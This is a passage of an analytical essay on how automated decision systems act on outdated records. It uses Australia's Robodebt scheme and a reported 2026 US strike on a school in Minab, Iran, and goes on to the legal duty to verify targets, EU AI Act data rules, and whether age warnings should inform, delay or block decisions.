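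Deanna Amato, a recipient, challenged a debt raised under the scheme. In November 2019, the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared by consent that averaged income had not been an adequate basis for finding that she owed the debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), a judgment approving the settlement of a class action, Justice Bernard Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

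A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and that officials had received early warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law. From March 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in individual appeals that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against these rulings. Each one corrected only one person's debt, and nothing forced the department to change its method, which it went on using for everybody else.

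The commission's 57 recommendations included a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how they work, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. But an appeal is a weak substitute for checking the data first, because it helps only people who know they can appeal and have the time and records to do it.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

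The public evidence points strongly to a US strike. Munitions experts identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only participant in the war known to have Tomahawks. The school building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. According to a Reuters investigation quoted by Airwars, the school's painted walls were visible in satellite images as early as 2018, and playground markings were visible in later ones. The school also had a website with photos of its pupils.

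Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the operation, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike". He did not accept responsibility and described the school as being on an active base. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible.

The explanation of how the strike happened comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN that, according to two people briefed on the preliminary findings, Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the error was probably in the intelligence. These accounts agree, but they all describe the same preliminary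 inquiry, so they are weaker evidence than separate investigations would be.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes this to three sources, who described repeated warnings to verify the information again. Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

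A more specific warning apparently never reached the commanders. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

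If both reports are right, people received the general warnings but did not act on them, and the correction never reached anyone who could act on it. Linking the databases would have solved only the second problem. AI agents fail in the same two ways when they ignore a refutation or never retrieve one.

### Was the software at fault?

Press accounts differ on AI's role in the deadly strike on an Iranian school. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought the base had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but describes a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list with too little human supervision.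 It quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime" rather than new technology.

Later reports put more weight on how people used the software. In *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays a US media report of 19 September that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI as causes of the strike on an Iranian primary school. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, a battlefield-intelligence platform made by the US company Palantir, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent target information.

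Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was to blame. According to 凤凰网, a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Maven may have worked as designed, as Palantir says, but staff may still have relied on it for a check it did not make. The US Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for the database of potential targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, while Central Command turned the information into coordinates. With the work divided between two organisations and a supplier's software, somebody had to be responsible for confirming that the building still matched its record. Public reports do not establish who that was.

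The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but it has not published them. Cohen reported that the investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. The DIA usually reviews notable strikes in depth, but it had not begun reviewing this one by early July. A US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years and involving several layers. In a letter of 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and why this one had stayed on the list. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) notes that they were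 still unpublished on 26 November.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict requires the attacker to check the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

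The United States and Iran have signed the protocol but not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the duty to verify binds every country as customary law. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The main dispute is over the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined the term as what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. During the negotiations, some governments wanted judgments of what is feasible to take into account anything relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC's 1987 commentary calls this too broad, because an army could then set aside its humanitarian obligations whenever they hindered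 its operations.

A commander who has minutes to respond to a rocket launcher can't verify much, but the base in Minab was a fixed site and, if Semafor's sources are right, had been on a list for years. Surprise may have mattered in the first hours of the war, but the military could have checked the building before the war began or left it out of the first wave, so it is hard to argue that verification wasn't feasible. A better defence is that the military had thousands of targets to check, while the reporters who found the school's website already knew which building to look up.

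The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard is harder to apply to the 2019 note, which was available to the US military as an organisation but perhaps not to anyone who approved the strike.

An earlier case shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when several organisations are involved. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook it for a military supply office. The databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia recommended against holding the aircrew responsible, because they had been given the wrong target, or the senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong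 information. But the committee also described the duty to verify targets as high, though not absolute, and said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. On that view, leaving the databases disconnected was a failure to meet the duty, even if no individual committed a crime.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the duty to check data between the companies that develop AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits.

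- **Data quality (Article 10).** The data used to train and test a system must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- **Robustness (Article 15).** A system must cope as well as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the suggested ways to do this.
- **Input data (Article 26).** A deployer that controls what goes into a system must ensure that this data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

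The Act originally applied these rules to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The rules would not have directly covered either failure, even if both had happened in Europe. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing an annual income by 26. If a court did treat a scheme like Robodebt as AI, Article 26 would be the most useful provision, because annual income is arguably not relevant data for a fortnightly entitlement, but the article doesn't explicitly require input data to be accurate or recent. The EU's general data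 protection law, which has applied since 2018, does require personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, whether or not the program using them counts as AI.

### Should a warning inform, delay or block?

None of these laws specifies what a program should do when a record is old. There are three main options, which differ in what happens if nobody responds:

- A warning that informs appears beside the record, and the decision goes ahead unless someone stops it.
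- A warning that delays holds the decision until someone has checked the record or a deadline passes.
- A warning that blocks holds the decision until a check has succeeded, however long that takes.

The case for only informing the person deciding is that age is a crude sign of error. Most old records of buildings are still correct, and that person may have information that the program lacks. But people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. Suppose 20 targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and 600 targets carry an age warning, including all 20 wrong ones. A target with a warning has a 3.3% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for the whole list. A commander in a hurry could easily see the warning as routine, even though striking all 600 would mean 20 strikes on the wrong building.

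A delay gives analysts time to separate those 20 from the other 580. If each check takes half an hour, checking all 600 takes 300 hours, or 12 hours each for 25 analysts. That is a small burden for a list prepared before a war. Delay does much more harm if a target may move within minutes, or if each day of waiting leaves one's own side exposed to attack.

Delaying and blocking differ only for records that nobody checks in time. Suppose the analysts can get recent images for 90% of the 600 targets and use them to find every error among those targets. Of the 60 left unchecked, two are probably wrong. A delay lets all 60 strikes go ahead at the deadline, while a block stops them all, so that the military gives up 58 legitimate strikes to avoid two mistaken ones. Whether that is worth it depends on the targets. Giving up strikes on 58 empty storehouses to save two schools would be an easy choice,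 but it would be much harder if the 58 targets were missile launchers about to fire on a city.

Blocking is easiest to defend when waiting does little harm, as with the 737 MAX software that switches MCAS off when the two vanes disagree. It would also have been easy to defend in Robodebt. At 5% interest, waiting six weeks for an employer's records on a A$5,850 debt would have cost the government about A$34. But the program has to block the right action. When a record is out of date, a welfare agency should block the demand for repayment and keep paying benefits, because stopping them would make people who depend on the money suffer for the agency's old data.

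The argument against strict blocks is that people under pressure find ways round them. The easiest way is to renew a record's date without looking at the building. Kaine wrote that the school had been repeatedly "revalidated as a legitimate military target", and The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the images used were seven years old. If each review renews the date, a record can look recent while the evidence behind it gets older. An age warning should therefore depend on the date of the latest image or other observation, not the date of the latest review. To override the warning, an official should have to record the reason and get the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for meeting the same deadline.

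Specific evidence that contradicts a record should prompt a stronger response than the record's age does. If an analyst notes that a building on a target list has become a school, the system should block the strike until someone resolves the conflict. Few targets will have such a note, so this rule would delay few legitimate strikes. Similarly, a tribunal ruling that a method of calculating debts is invalid should stop every debt calculated that way, including those not under appeal. In both cases, the block can work only if the correction reaches the program that makes the decision, which requires a link between the databases and a person with a duty to act on the corrections.
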